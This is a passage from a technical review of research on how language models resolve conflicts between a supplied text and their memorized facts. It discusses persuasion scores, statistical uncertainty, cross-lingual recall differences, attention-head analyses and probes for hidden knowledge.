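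To test the scores, Du and colleagues built 600 short contexts for each of 122 types of question and ran them through six Pythia models. For 95% to 100% of the open question types, depending on the model, contexts that mentioned the person or thing in the question were significantly more persuasive than contexts that did not. This is strong evidence that the scores respond to relevance, but the evidence that they track whether a model follows the context is weaker. For 59% of open question types and 34% of yes-or-no types, contexts that led Pythia-6.9B to give the context's answer scored significantly higher than contexts that left its original answer in place.

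The scores also varied between the two open wordings of a question. The researchers attribute this to the unfinished sentence, which allows more kinds of continuation than a direct question. Whatever the cause, a persuasion score from one wording, like any other result from one wording, may not hold for others.

To save computation, the researchers looked only at the model's next token, so the score cannot distinguish answers that begin with the same token, such as New York and New Delhi. A high score also does not show which way the answers moved. For example, a text naming Linz could raise the score by making the model answer Salzburg. The coherent persuasion score of Marjanović and colleagues has the same problem.

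*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures change in a fixed direction, towards a chosen target answer. In the simplest version, the score is the target answer's probability with the text minus its probability without the text. For Linz, this gives 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 for the conflicting text and 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 for the irrelevant one. The difference between the two scores is 0.50, which matches the 50 points from the simple count.

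Other versions of the score let researchers treat some wrong answers as closer to the target than others, which is useful for dates and quantities. But the score requires a finite list of possible answers, and Nguyen and colleagues also used only the next token in their experiments. For free-form answers about people and places, counts of grouped outputs in the four conditions are easier to interpret. The distribution scores are most useful when researchers have token probabilities and expect effects too small to change the output.

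### Reporting outputs that match neither answer

A study should report the share of outputs in every category, including those that match neither expected answer, which can be common for obscure facts. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models about 200 facts and labelled an output "neither" if it hedged, gave several answers or named something new. For the less familiar facts, the share of these outputs ranged from 22% for Llama 4 Maverick to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main analysis excluded all "neither" outputs, which reduced the sample from 4,799 responses to 3,805. Any comparison between familiar and obscure facts therefore uses unequal fractions of the original data.

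Some outputs contain both the memorized answer and the context answer, as in "The capital is Warsaw, not London", so searching for a name is not enough to label them. Lou and colleagues therefore use four labels: memory only, context only, both and neither. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave the memory answer alone in 33.7% of cases and the context answer alone in 49.4%. The other 16.9% contained both or neither, and the main results do not separate the two. They should be reported separately, because an answer that mentions both sources may be the most useful to a reader, while an answer that matches neither may be an invention.

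Forced choice hides these cases. Fouilhé and colleagues labelled answers in two ways, by the generated text and by the candidates' probabilities. The two methods had a correlation of 0.98 on memory-following but 0.73 on context-following, mainly because models sometimes generated a third answer, which filler made more common. When Fouilhé and colleagues compared the effect of filler across all 31 models, they used the probability method, so the comparison cannot show how much of each drop in context-following would have been a rise in third answers in the generated text.

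### Results per wording and their uncertainty

Studies should report the result for each wording as well as the average. For Qwen3-14B, the average over five wordings would hide that one gave 0% memory-following and another 95%. With 20 wordings, a study can report the range and put the full list in an appendix. It should also show the difference between the conflicting and irrelevant conditions for each wording, since the baseline may vary as much as the result.

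Outputs for different wordings of the same question are correlated, so they are not independent evidence. If a model has memorized Varn's birthplace well, then under most wordings it will tend to give that answer instead of the one in the text. Two hundred questions with 20 wordings each produce 4,000 outputs per condition. If those outputs were independent, the standard error for a rate near 50% would be about 0.8 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same question, it is about 2.6 points.

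In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found errors of this size in real tests. MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and treating translations of a problem as related made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, treating questions about the same passage as related made it three times as large.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per question. For question *k*, let *d*ₖ be the share of context answers with the conflicting text minus the share with the irrelevant text, averaged over all wordings. With *K* questions and a mean difference of *d̄*, the standard error is

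SE = √[Σ(*d*ₖ − *d̄*)² / (*K*(*K* − 1))].

Suppose the mean difference across 200 questions is 50 points, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is then about 2.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 46 to 54 points. Because each question serves as its own control, differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses an equivalent approach called resampling. Each test question has six paraphrases, and the analysis repeatedly draws questions at random, keeping each question's paraphrases together, to see how much the result varies. Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. A conflict study could do the same by running the irrelevant-text condition twice. If the share of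 Linz answers often differs by 10 points between those two runs, a 10-point difference on a single question is weak evidence that the conflicting text had an effect.

Adding questions usually improves the overall estimate more than taking extra samples per question. In Miller's example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, sampling each answer twice reduced the variance by a third, but no number of repeated samples could reduce it by more than two-thirds. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling, is a poor substitute for repeated sampling because it changes the behaviour under study. It can also increase the variation between questions by turning a 55% preference into an answer the model always gives. Researchers who care about individual questions still need many wordings, since a baseline of 5 in 20 is very uncertain.

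Grouping outputs by question does not account for the choice of wordings when every question uses the same few templates. If the 47,299 prompts in the capitals replication were independent, the standard error for a single template would be about 0.2 points, but they are not independent because they concern only 218 countries. Even a correct standard error for that template would not include the effect of switching to another template, which can change the result by 95 points. A study with five shared templates samples only five wordings, however many countries it includes, so its claims about wording in general should be cautious.

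## Memory that differs between languages

A model's memorized answer can depend on the language of the question. Suppose the invented composer Ilse Varn was born in Graz, and a model answers Graz in English but Linz in Bengali when asked for her birthplace. A document naming Linz then contradicts the model's memory in English and agrees with it in Bengali.

| Document | Question in English (memory answer: Graz) | Question in Bengali (memory answer: Linz) |
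|---|---|---|
| Says Graz | Agreement | Conflict |
| Says Linz | Conflict | Agreement |

A study that records a model's memorized answers in English but runs its conflict test in Bengali can misclassify questions whose memorized answers differ between the two languages. Suppose the model's memorized answer is Graz in English and Linz in Bengali. If the document says Linz and the model ignores it, the model will still answer Linz, and the study will label the answer context-following. If the document says Graz, the study will drop the question because the document matches the English answer, even though it conflicts with the Bengali one.

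Questions whose memorized answer changes with the language are common. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini the same 898 factual questions in ten languages, without giving it any documents. It answered 52.7% correctly in English and 26.1% in Bengali, so it must have answered at least 26.6% of the questions, about 239, correctly in English but wrongly in Bengali.

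### Measuring consistency across languages

The most direct measure of cross-language consistency is the share of questions that a model answers the same way in two languages. This share tends to rise with accuracy, because two right answers always match. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted a measure that was independent of accuracy. From two existing datasets, they took the 6,792 fill-in-the-blank questions that were available in all of 17 languages, each with about ten candidate answers, and had models rank the candidates by probability. If P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that two languages have in common, and *N* is the number of candidates, the score for a question is

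Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × P@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = e^(*N*−*j*) / Σₖ e^(*N*−*k*).

The average over all questions is called RankC. With ten candidates, the first term has 63% of the weight and the second 23%. If the English ranking begins with Graz and Linz, the Bengali one begins with Linz and Graz, and the other eight places match, the score is 37%, although the two answers differ. Two unrelated rankings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average. RankC is therefore not the share of matching answers. BLOOM-3b, the least consistent of the three main models, averages 25%, which is not far above chance.

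Making BLOOM about five times larger raised its average RankC by only 2 points. Consistency was higher between languages that share many word pieces, but answers could differ even between closely related languages. Russian and Ukrainian were BLOOM-3b's most consistent pair, yet the model gave David Cameron's place of work as London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian.

RankC is still used, for example as the main consistency metric in *PolyFact* (2026), but it needs a fixed list of candidate answers. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) measured consistency in free-form answers in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They sorted pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right, then compared consistency within each group. This shows whether a method makes answers more consistent or only more accurate.

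Recent models still recall facts unevenly across languages. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on ECLeKTic, a set of questions about topics that have a Wikipedia page in only one of the test's twelve languages. Claude Opus 4.7 was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in the other languages than in the language of the page, and Gemini 3 Flash was 8.0 points less accurate. On school mathematics problems, both models had gaps of about a point or less.

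A small gap can also mean that a model knows very little. Gemma-3-1B had a gap of only 0.8 points on ECLeKTic, but it answered only about 5% of the questions correctly in any language. Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times per language and estimated the ratio of the success rate in other languages to the rate in the page's language. The ratio was 0.735 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.48 for Gemma-3-1B. At 0.735, a fact that the model recalls in eight of ten runs in the page's language would be recalled in about six of ten runs in another language.

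### Separate memories or failed recall

A model that gives a wrong answer in Bengali could have stored a different claim in that language, or it could have stored the right fact but usually fail to retrieve it when asked in Bengali. Matching answers don't show that two languages share one stored fact, because the model could have learned it separately in each. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) proposes testing this by editing a fact in one language and checking whether the answer changes in others.

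Qi and colleagues ran a small version of this test on BLOOM-3b. They edited the model's weights so that, in English, it favoured Microsoft over Apple as Steve Jobs's employer. The model then favoured Microsoft in Spanish and Vietnamese too, but still favoured Apple in Hungarian and Greek. The pattern was the same for all six facts they edited, which suggests that this model shared some knowledge between some languages.

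Larger models can often recall a fact they miss in one language by reasoning in another. In the recall test by Diskind and colleagues, accuracy was 66.5% for English questions and 44.4% for Bengali ones. Reasoning in Bengali before answering hardly helped (44.8%), but reasoning in English raised accuracy on the Bengali questions to 61.2%. Letting the model choose its reasoning language and taking a majority vote over 13 attempts raised Bengali accuracy further, to 69.1%. The model had therefore stored many of the facts it missed when first asked in Bengali. The result does not show that the languages share one memory, though, since a model with a separate English memory would also benefit from switching to English.

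In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the gap between languages comes from less stable answers rather than different underlying answers. They sampled ten answers to each question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging over more samples brought the answers in different languages closer together. They estimate that for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, responses in the original language and in the others centre on the same answer.

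That estimate is generous because it counts every question for which the two averages were too close to tell apart, and because it pools eleven languages, so errors in different directions can cancel. But one of the study's examples shows why stability matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gives 1992 in Hindi as the year Kreeda Bharti was established, but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew. When the researchers varied the sampling temperature on this question, the answers averaged 1991.7 at the default setting, with a spread of 8.4 years. At temperature zero the model always answered 1986, so a study that used only that setting would have recorded a firm false belief.

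Names seem to cause much of the gap between languages. When Piratla and colleagues kept the names in a translated question as they appeared in the original language, 60% to 70% of the gap disappeared for Gemini 2.0 models. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) likewise reports that models are more consistent between languages when they match names well. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency also depends on language family and script.

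Together, these studies suggest that a wrong answer in a less-used language is often a failure of recall or an unstable guess. Separate beliefs in different languages remain possible for some facts, and a single answer per language is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### CLEAR's four tasks and two rates

Zhao, Huang and colleagues built CLEAR, the most direct test of context-memory conflict across languages. It covers Afrikaans, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Icelandic, Japanese, Swahili and Turkish. They tested six models on the 898 questions from PopQA and on 1,000 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require some reasoning.

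In the first task, a model answers a question without a document. In the second, it reads a document in the language of the question, and in the third, it reads one in another language. In the fourth, it reads two contradictory documents in different languages.

CLEAR's two main measures are:

- **stubborn rate**: of the questions a model first answered correctly, the share on which it still gives the right answer after reading a false document
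- **persuasion rate**: of the questions it first answered wrongly, the share on which it gives the right answer after reading a true document

The paper gives average rates on PopQA of 13.4% and 81.0% when the documents are in the same language as the question. The two rates need not add up to 100% because they come from different questions and different documents. Neither rate measures how often a model adopted the false document's answer, since a model that abandons the right answer might give the document's answer or a new one.

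The prompt told models to answer from the document, as in Kortukov and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, so the stubborn rate might be much higher with a prompt that let models choose between the document and their memory.

### Why CLEAR's languages are hard to compare

Each rate depends on which questions the model got right in that language. These are GPT-4o-mini's results on PopQA, with question counts worked out from its accuracy:

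| Language | Right without a document | Questions behind stubborn rate | Stubborn rate | Questions behind persuasion rate | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 473 | 10.2% | 425 | 79.5% |
| Afrikaans | 47.3% | 425 | 9.2% | 473 | 85.6% |
| Chinese | 27.6% | 248 | 13.3% | 650 | 84.5% |
| Bengali | 26.1% | 234 | 13.3% | 664 | 81.2% |

When the context contradicts its memorized answers, GPT-4o-mini keeps them more often in Bengali than in English. But the facts it can recall in Bengali are probably better known, and models tend to keep well-known answers more often. Suppose that it also answered all 234 of the Bengali questions correctly in English, and that it kept 38 of those English answers (16%) and 10 of its other 239 (4%). Its overall English rate would be about 10%, which is lower than its Bengali rate, even though it kept its answers to the shared questions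 more often in English.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that models have stronger memories of these facts in Chinese and Japanese, where the average stubborn rates were 16.4% and 15.3%, than in Afrikaans, where the average was 10.7%. But the six models answered an average of 39% of the questions correctly in Afrikaans, compared with 28% in Chinese and Japanese. The difference in question sets may explain some of this but is unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B was about equally accurate in Afrikaans and Chinese, yet its stubborn rate was 9.6% in Afrikaans and 18.6% in Chinese.

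Unstable recall can push the rates the other way. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that answers vary significantly more from run to run in languages with less training text. Suppose a false document determines 85% of outputs in each of two languages, and the model answers from memory in the rest. If those answers from memory repeat its right answer 95% of the time in one language and 65% in the other, the stubborn rates will be about 14% and 10%. A bias of this size matters because CLEAR's averages for the ten languages differ by at most 5.7 points.

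CLEAR has no effective check for unstable memorized answers. The researchers asked each question three times with identical wording at a temperature of 0.01 and recorded the most common answer. At that temperature the three runs will nearly always agree, so the majority vote adds little. They kept wrong answers as "biased memories genuinely stored in model parameters", but the prompt required the name of a person, place or object and didn't allow the model to express doubt. The persuasion rate therefore combines corrected misconceptions with replaced guesses and cases where the document supplied an answer the model didn't know.

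The average stubborn rate on StrategyQA, which uses yes-or-no questions, was 28.4%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues attribute this to models trusting their own reasoning, but some of the difference between the datasets could come from the answer format. A model that guesses randomly on a yes-or-no question will repeat its earlier answer half the time, while one that guesses randomly at a name will almost never do so.

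### Translation and name matching

Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the questions and documents, and people checked the translations. A translation can keep the meaning and still make a fact harder to recall, for instance by spelling a name in an unusual way. If the tested model then gets the question wrong, the study counts the fact as missing from the model's memory, though it might have recalled the fact with a more common spelling.

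Grading adds error too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models tested, judged whether each PopQA answer named the right person or thing. It accepted more answers than exact string matching did, by an average of 3.5 percentage points in English, 6.6 in Bengali and 8.1 in Icelandic. For Aya-Expanse-8B in Bengali, accuracy was 10.1% according to the judge, but the reported gap implies only 1.6% by exact match. The stubborn rate for that model would be calculated from about 91 questions using the judge's grades, or about 14 using exact match.

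The judge is probably more accurate than exact matching, which rejects harmless differences in spelling. But Piratla and colleagues checked their own language-model judge by hand and found slightly more errors outside English. A wrongly rejected answer also inflates the persuasion rate. If the model spells a name correctly but unusually, the judge may mark it wrong. When the model then copies the standard spelling from a document, this counts as a corrected belief.

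The same difficulty affects one of CLEAR's main conclusions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue that, on factual questions, documents in Latin-script languages such as Swahili and Icelandic correct errors better than documents in Chinese or Japanese. But when the question and document were in the same language, persuasion rates were higher in Chinese (83.0%) and Japanese (82.4%) than in Icelandic (79.3%) and Swahili (77.7%). The claimed advantage must therefore come from cases where the two languages differed. In those cases, a model may take its answer from a Chinese document but misspell the name in Latin letters.

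### The pull of the question's language

A model may also favour a document simply because it is in the language of the question. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where's Waldo?*. They gave eight models two documents that contradicted each other about a fact, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and changed only the language of the question. To remove most of the influence of memory, they kept only facts that postdated each model's training and that the model answered wrongly in both languages when it had no documents.

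Models gave the non-English document's answer an average of 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that document's language than when it was in English. When the researchers swapped the two versions of the fact, models still favored the document in the question's language. If the English document merely lacked the fact, the proprietary models showed little or no preference.

CLEAR's fourth task fits this result. Its results table groups questions by whether the model's memory was right in the languages of the true and false documents. According to the caption, the groups describe the documents, but the main text and the numbers fit memory better. When memory was wrong in both languages, GPT-4o-mini chose the right PopQA answer 50.1% of the time if the question was in the true document's language, and 11.9% if it was in the false document's language. Across the six models,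 this difference was 35 to 49 percentage points.

Memory had a much smaller effect. When the question was in the true document's language, models did 2 to 15 points better if their memory was right only in that language than if it was right only in the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the question's language activates one of the model's memories. That may be true, but most of the effect of the question's language appears even when neither memory is right.

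### What a fairer comparison needs

To compare languages, researchers should use the same questions in each. To measure stubbornness, they could keep only the questions that a model answers correctly in every language, but this leaves at most 234 PopQA questions for GPT-4o-mini, and those will mostly concern well-known facts. They could instead keep every question and measure how much a document changes the answers in each language, using irrelevant text in that language as the control. This avoids sorting questions by whether a single answer was right or wrong.

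Each question also needs several wordings in each language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* found that rewording changed answers more often in 45 other languages than in English, so using one wording per language is least reliable where recall is weakest. Several wordings also show how much disagreement to expect within a language. If a model answers Graz 80% of the time and Linz 20% in English, but 60% and 40% in Bengali, an English answer and a Bengali answer will differ 44% of the time. Two English answers will differ 32% of the time and two Bengali answers 48%, an average of 40%, so only 4 of the 44 percentage points reflect a difference between the languages.

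Grading should not depend on spelling where possible. Piratla and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on questions whose answer is a year, which a simple program can check in any language. Where the answers are names, people who read each language should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it rejected.

Finally, researchers should record the memory answer in the language of the final question, since that is the closest available estimate of how the model would answer without the document. CLEAR's printed definitions use one symbol for both the language of the memory and the language of the document. This is harmless when the two languages match, but it leaves the memory language unclear in the third task. If a Bengali document precedes an English question, the English memory answer should determine the label. Recording the Bengali memory answer as well would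 let researchers check whether the document makes the model more likely to give that answer.

Some facts are easier to recall in another language than in English, as with Kreeda Bharti in Hindi, so English is not a safe default even for models trained mostly on English text. The reasoning setting should also stay the same. Bajpai and colleagues report that when two Gemini models reasoned about translated ECLeKTic questions, about 96% of their reasoning tokens were in English. Turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash widened its gap between languages from 6.4 to 13.3 points. CLEAR turned reasoning off throughout, so its memory answers may not match what the same models would recall when they reason first.

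## What unstable recall does to internal explanations

Some researchers look inside the model for what makes it follow a text or its memory. They usually label outputs as memory-following or context-following, as behavioural studies do, then look for parts of the network that behave differently in the two groups. If some of the "memory" answers were guesses, the researchers may mistake the parts involved in guessing for the source of memory.

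Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. To explain a model's outputs, researchers may look for particular heads or for a direction in the activations, a pattern that is stronger in one group of outputs than in the other.

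A simple way to find a direction is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's. Let **m** be the average for real recall, **u** for guesses and **c** for answers taken from the text. If a share *g* of the answers labelled memory-following are guesses, the result is

(1 − *g*)**m** + *g***u** − **c** = (1 − *g*)(**m** − **c**) + *g*(**u** − **c**).

With *g* = 0.4, the difference between guessing and following the text gets 40% of the weight. Strengthening this direction might then make a model less certain as well as more reliant on memory. The context-following group can also include answers from memory. These made up one in six of the group's outputs in the earlier calculation where the text stated one of the model's own answers.

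### Separating recall from guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested how much such mixtures matter. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Earlier studies had kept every correct completion. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL in CounterFact, a widely used dataset, and found 510 that probably relied on shortcuts such as how a name sounds and 365 about subjects probably too obscure for the model to have memorized.

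They built new datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, using the ParaRel templates. An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appeared for only one. To collect answers based on shortcuts, they asked about invented people and kept confident answers that matched a known bias. Exact recall required a confident, correct answer about a popular subject, with no sign of a shortcut. Only 191 facts met this standard for GPT-2 XL.

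They then applied causal tracing, a method for finding which activations an answer depends on. The researcher first corrupts the subject's name inside the network, which makes the answer less probable. The researcher then restores the original activation at one position in one layer and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

The most important activations for exact recall were in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. This matches an influential earlier account of where models store facts. Late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesses, and no single position stood out for shortcuts.

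When the researchers mixed the three groups in nearly equal parts, the average looked like the result for exact recall, although 67% of the items were not exact recall. This can happen when the effect is much stronger in one group. Suppose restoring an activation recovers 60% of the lost probability for the 33% of items that are exact recall, and 5% for the rest. The average is about 23%, which would show up as a clear peak even though the activation hardly matters for most items.

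Another test blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. The answer's probability fell by 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses. An earlier study that did not separate the two had found a drop of 60%, which Saynova and colleagues suggest was an average over both.

Consistency across wordings was essential for separating these groups, but the exact-recall items were also correct and popular, so the tracing results do not isolate the effect of stability. The top-three rule is also lenient. If Graz and Linz were both among a model's top three answers for every wording of the question about Ilse Varn, both would count as confident, even if the model's first choice kept changing. Because exact recall required a correct answer, the datasets have no group for memorized answers that are stable but wrong, which Kortukov and colleagues hoped to study.

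### Memory heads and context heads

The best-known internal explanation of context-memory conflict comes from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They used false statements about capitals, as Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had done, and scored each attention head by how much it contributed to the memorized capital compared with the one in the prompt. In the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, they found "memory heads", which contributed more to the memorized capital, and "context heads", which contributed more to the capital in the prompt.

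The researchers used path patching to test whether the heads cause the behaviour. They replaced the false capital in the prompt with an "unknown" token, ran the model, and recorded one head's activation. They then ran the original prompt with only that head's activation replaced by the recorded one, and measured how much the model's preference between the two capitals changed. They ranked the heads by this effect and switched some of them off. Across eight models, this could raise the average share of answers that gave the memorized capital from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share that gave the prompt's capital from 50.3% to 88.8%.

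These large effects show that the heads influence which answer the model gives, but they are weaker evidence that the heads retrieve a stored fact. In another test, the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, and GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues traced these answers and found that the model was copying the true capital from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country's name.

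The heads identified using capital cities also worked less well on other facts. For official languages, switching off context heads raised the share of GPT-2 XL's outputs that matched its memorized answer from 42.2% to 74.4%, but the share that matched neither the memorized answer nor the context rose from zero to 15.8%. Those unmatched outputs could result from damage caused by switching off the heads, or they could be other answers from an unstable memory that the context had suppressed.

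### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can depend on how the prompt states the false claim. They used either a single sentence or a longer passage that supported the claim with invented detail. In Gemma-2B, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in the single-sentence test. These are the changes in that probability, in percentage points, when they removed each head:

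| Head (layer, number) | Single sentence | Longer passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 |

Two of the four heads had the opposite effect with the longer passage. The paper calls all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition, a head whose removal helps the context answer would be a memory head.

Combining interventions also gave unexpected results. With the longer passage, the memorized capital had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing a head can change what later heads do, because their role can depend on what earlier heads have written.

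Li, Chen and Tong explain this with a small theoretical model in which one head learns both to recall facts and to repeat earlier text. Let *C*₁ be how strongly the head attends to the earlier text and *C*₃ how strongly it promotes the token it finds there. Let *C*₂ and *C*₄ be the same quantities for the subject and the memorized fact. The model gives the memorized answer if

e^(*C*₁) × *C*₃ < e^(*C*₂) × *C*₄.

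They expect these strengths to vary from case to case in real models. If so, a head could act as a memory head for a well-known capital and as a context head for an obscure one. They did not test this, because their experiments varied the form of the conflict but not the stability of recall.

A model can also have two competing memories. For each rival answer, *Where Knowledge Collides* selects the 30 attention heads that contribute most to it. Intervening on these heads changed the model's answer more successfully than intervening on whole layers. If a model has learned both Graz and Linz, a study that records only Graz as the memory answer may miss the heads that promote Linz, or classify them as context heads when the text names Linz.

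Instruction tuning seems to change heads' roles less than the form of the conflict does. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Mostly the same heads mattered in both versions, and only two or three per model family switched between favouring memory and favouring context. These comparisons held the form of the conflict fixed, so they do not contradict the reversals in Gemma.

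In the base models, suppressing five context heads lowered context-following by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing five memory heads raised it by only 8 to 20. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since the base models already followed the context 65% to 87% of the time. Missing knowledge could also contribute, because suppressing a memory head should have little effect on a fact the model never learned.

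### How the studies checked what the model knew

The standards of evidence for calling something a memory differed widely:

| Study | Memory answer | Evidence that the model knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Saynova and colleagues, exact recall | Correct answer | In the top three for at least five wordings, about a popular subject, no sign of a shortcut |
| Jin and colleagues, capitals | Correct capital | Correct without the false statement |
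| Li, Chen and Tong, analysis of heads | Correct capital | Correct completion of one unfinished sentence |
| Li, Chen and Tong, tests of interventions | Correct answer | Average accuracy only |
| Pandere and colleagues | First correct name that is a single token | None |

For capitals, a weak check may be good enough. When Li, Chen and Tong replaced their standard sentence with randomly chosen rewordings, the accuracy of Gemma and two Llama models on capitals changed by no more than half a percentage point. The same change raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on book authors from 55.6% to 82.3% and lowered Llama 2 7B's from 81.4% to 60.1%. At least a fifth of the answers about authors must have switched between right and wrong in both Llama models, so a list of facts that a model "knows" would depend heavily on which sentence the researchers used.

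Missing knowledge also changes how well an intervention seems to work. Li, Chen and Tong developed a method that strengthens or weakens only those attention heads whose effect is the same in every form of conflict. When the prompt contained a one-sentence false claim about a company's founder, the method raised Gemma's accuracy from 2.7% to 39.5%. Gemma's accuracy was only 47.0% without the false claim, so the method had restored most of what the model could recall from that wording.

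The weak check is a bigger problem in Pandere and colleagues' study. About 70% of their prompts for Llama and Qwen were about athletes' sports, and only 20 of 764 were about capitals. If a model has not memorized an athlete's sport, a head that promotes common sports in general could be mistaken for a memory head. Context heads are easier to identify, because a model can copy a sport from the prompt whether or not it has memorized the correct one.

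### Answers a model encodes but rarely states

If a model's answers vary, its activations might still favour one of them consistently. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied a related possibility, which they call hidden knowledge: a model's activations may distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities do. For each question, they compare every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and define

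*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The score for an answer can come from the model's output or from a probe that reads its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if *K* is higher with the probe than with any output-based score.

They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used a language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma usually answered BMW:

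| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three pairs, the model's own true-or-false judgements in five, and the probe in all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", is below 0.5, so the probe doesn't classify even that answer as correct.

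Across the three models, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 7.2% of all questions, no sampled answer was correct and the right answer had a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

This complicates conflict studies that check whether a model ever gives the context answer without the text. A text naming Volvo Buses would pass that check, since Gemma never gave this answer in 1,000 attempts. If Gemma then answered "Volvo Buses", the text might have helped it recall something it had already encoded. It would still be correct to label the output context-following, but the label would not mean that the information was new to the model.

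However, Gekhman and colleagues do not show that the internal ranking is stable. Their full definition averages *K* over all paraphrases of a question, but they tested only one wording of each to save computation. Their probe also scores answers for correctness, and a correct answer need not be the model's memory answer. If a model gives BMW under every wording but the probe scores Volvo Buses higher, we cannot tell from the probe alone which of the two is the model's memory answer.

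### What the probe adds

A probe's result also depends on how researchers train it. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, using its most probable answer as the correct example and a wrong sampled answer as the incorrect one. Such a probe might learn to prefer answers the model is likely to produce, but that would not explain why it ranks BMW below an answer the model never gave.

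*LUMOS* (2026) trains its probes on one correct and one incorrect answer per question, taking the incorrect answer from the model's own outputs where possible. It selects the layer that works best on separate development data, then reports the average score the probe gives to correct answers. This average is hard to interpret by itself, because a probe that gave high scores to every answer would also have a high average.

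Poor labels can make a probe seem to detect something it does not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write conclusions to logical arguments. When they labelled the conclusions by keyword overlap, a probe seemed to predict which were correct, but ten surface features of the text, such as its length, did slightly better. With labels from two language-model judges, the surface features beat a 4-billion-parameter model's probe by 12 to 13 percentage points. A probe trained on labels based on a single closed-book answer could similarly learn to detect guessing or a familiar answer format.

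Villuri and colleagues also argue that much "hidden" knowledge is already visible in output probabilities. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered yes to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model was biased toward yes, and correcting this with one number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe beat the output scores by less than one percentage point.

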